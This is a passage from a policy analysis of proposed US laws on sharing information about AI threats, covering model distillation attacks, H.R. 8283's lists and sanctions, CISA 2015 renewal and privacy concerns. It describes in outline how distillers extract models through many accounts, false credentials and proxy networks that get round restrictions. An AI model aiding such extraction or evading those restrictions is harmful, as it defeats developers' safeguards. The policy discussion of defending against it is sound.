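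Harrigan fears that Chinese companies will stay six to 12 months behind American ones by distilling American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, then overtake them. It is uncertain how much distillation helps them keep up. In April, Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She still thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

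NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. The definition would not amend CISA 2015, but it could help a developer if a customer sued over a flagged account. The developer could show that it had followed a federal standard when flagging the account, which would be evidence of reasonable care but would not require a court to dismiss the case.

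#### Lists and sanctions

H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill as introduced in April targets the "model extraction attack", meaning the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" to build or improve another model. The querying must do at least one of the following:

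- get around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

Under the last of these, a breach of contract is enough, whereas CISA 2015 excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service or licensing agreements. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, their focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule.

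The Commerce Department would set up a channel for developers to "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially share information" about these attacks. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the President could block their property. The bill's definition of an attack requires querying a model, so despite its title, the bill would not cover a thief who breaks into a server and copies the weights.

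The channel would give developers limited protection. A statute enacted since 2009 creates its own FOIA exemption only if it cites the relevant part of FOIA. H.R. 8283 does not, so Commerce would have to rely on the ordinary exemption for confidential commercial information. The bill as introduced also has no ban on regulatory use, no antitrust exemption and no protection from lawsuits, and it does not override the Stored Communications Act. If the data qualifies as an indicator, a developer would do better to send it through the CISA agency's web form before contacting Commerce.

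The definition could also cover people Congress probably does not have in mind. Suppose a university laboratory in Germany, using its own name, trains a small model on answers from a developer's model, in breach of the developer's terms. The bill as introduced treats any foreign person who conducts an extraction attack as an "entity of concern", whatever their country. If the official assessment identified the laboratory, it would belong on the public list, and the President could sanction it.

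In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. LawAI, a legal research institute, questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. By contrast, *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls for the government to go further and also address distillers' access to advanced chips.

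### How the proposals handle the three cases

| Proposal | Stolen weights | Distillation | Request for help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5079 | Keeps present protection until 2035 | Still disputed | Still probably outside CISA 2015 |
| CNAS proposal | No change needed | Could bring sharing under CISA 2015's protections | No change |
| Secure AI Act (2024, not enacted) | Voluntary report, no lawsuit protection | The same | The same, if the model increased the danger |
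| H.R. 9333 | Perhaps the flaw the thief used | Perhaps a flaw the distiller used | The flaw in the model's safeguards, but not the user |
| Harrigan and Whitesides bill | Not its subject | Voluntary standards | Not its subject |
| H.R. 8283, as introduced | Not covered | Channel to Commerce, list and sanctions | Not covered |

The gap is widest for the user seeking a biological weapon. The July 2026 antitrust bill would let developers warn each other about such a user, but it would not change privacy law. Stolen weights give Congress more reason to improve security than to change the sharing law. Another bipartisan Senate proposal would have the NSA write a security playbook covering weight theft and insider threats, according to SC Media.

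### Should Congress extend the law unchanged or amend it?

One argument for extending the law without changes is that the renewal is already deadlocked, and new wording would give senators more to disagree about before the December 11 deadline. Another is that the current text already covers the malware, hostile addresses and software flaws that companies ordinarily share.

A list of AI threats could also become outdated. If Congress named distillation but not jailbreaks, a plaintiff might argue that it had excluded jailbreaks deliberately. The current definitions are vague about AI, but they have already been applied to attacks that nobody foresaw in 2015.

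Michaels, Egan and Daniel reply that companies already share less because this vagueness leaves them unsure what the law covers. They say extending the law unchanged would be a "missed opportunity". They also point out that the Trump administration's AI plans rely on voluntary cooperation and existing channels for sharing vulnerabilities.

Toner's testimony supports part of this argument. She told senators that AI companies already share some information about distillation under CISA 2015, but that private conversations suggested their legal departments were limiting what they shared. The lawyers were concerned about antitrust, however, and she asked for Justice Department guidance rather than a new definition. Guidance would be quicker than a statute but could not stop a private lawsuit. She also warned that measures aimed only at distillation could draw resources away from worse threats,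 such as Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks.

The uncertainty about distillation is a good reason to amend the law, but not to let it lapse while Congress debates the wording. The medium-term renewal that Daniel now prefers would give Congress time for that debate.

#### The privacy objection

According to the CNAS commentary, ten years of practice have done much to settle the privacy concerns of 2015. The official reviews support that claim less strongly than the commentary suggests, and they mostly concern technical data. Evidence of distillation, by contrast, describes how customers behave. Query patterns, payment details and prompts can reveal what a customer is working on, even one who has done nothing wrong.

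Suppose Congress classified distillation as a threat and "unusual query patterns" as indicators. A developer that suspected a medical researcher of distillation could then send her account name and the relevant prompts to competitors and the government, despite the Stored Communications Act. The duty to remove personal information would not protect her much, because her identity would be directly related to the suspected threat. If the developer was wrong, she might never find out that it had shared her information, and section 1505 might prevent her from suing.

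The objection would be even stronger if Congress extended the definition to dangerous conversations, such as those about biological weapons. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act already lets a company report a credible threat to life to an American agency, so a broader rule would mostly let companies share less urgent conversations, or share with recipients who cannot act on them.

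Congress could answer much of the objection by defining distillation narrowly. It could borrow the parts of H.R. 8283 on using false credentials and evading technical barriers, and leave out the part on breaching contract terms. The definition would then cover the proxy networks that disguise distillers, but not a researcher who used her own name and only breached a contract. Congress could also require companies to hash account names and omit prompts unless the recipient needs them to recognize the method.
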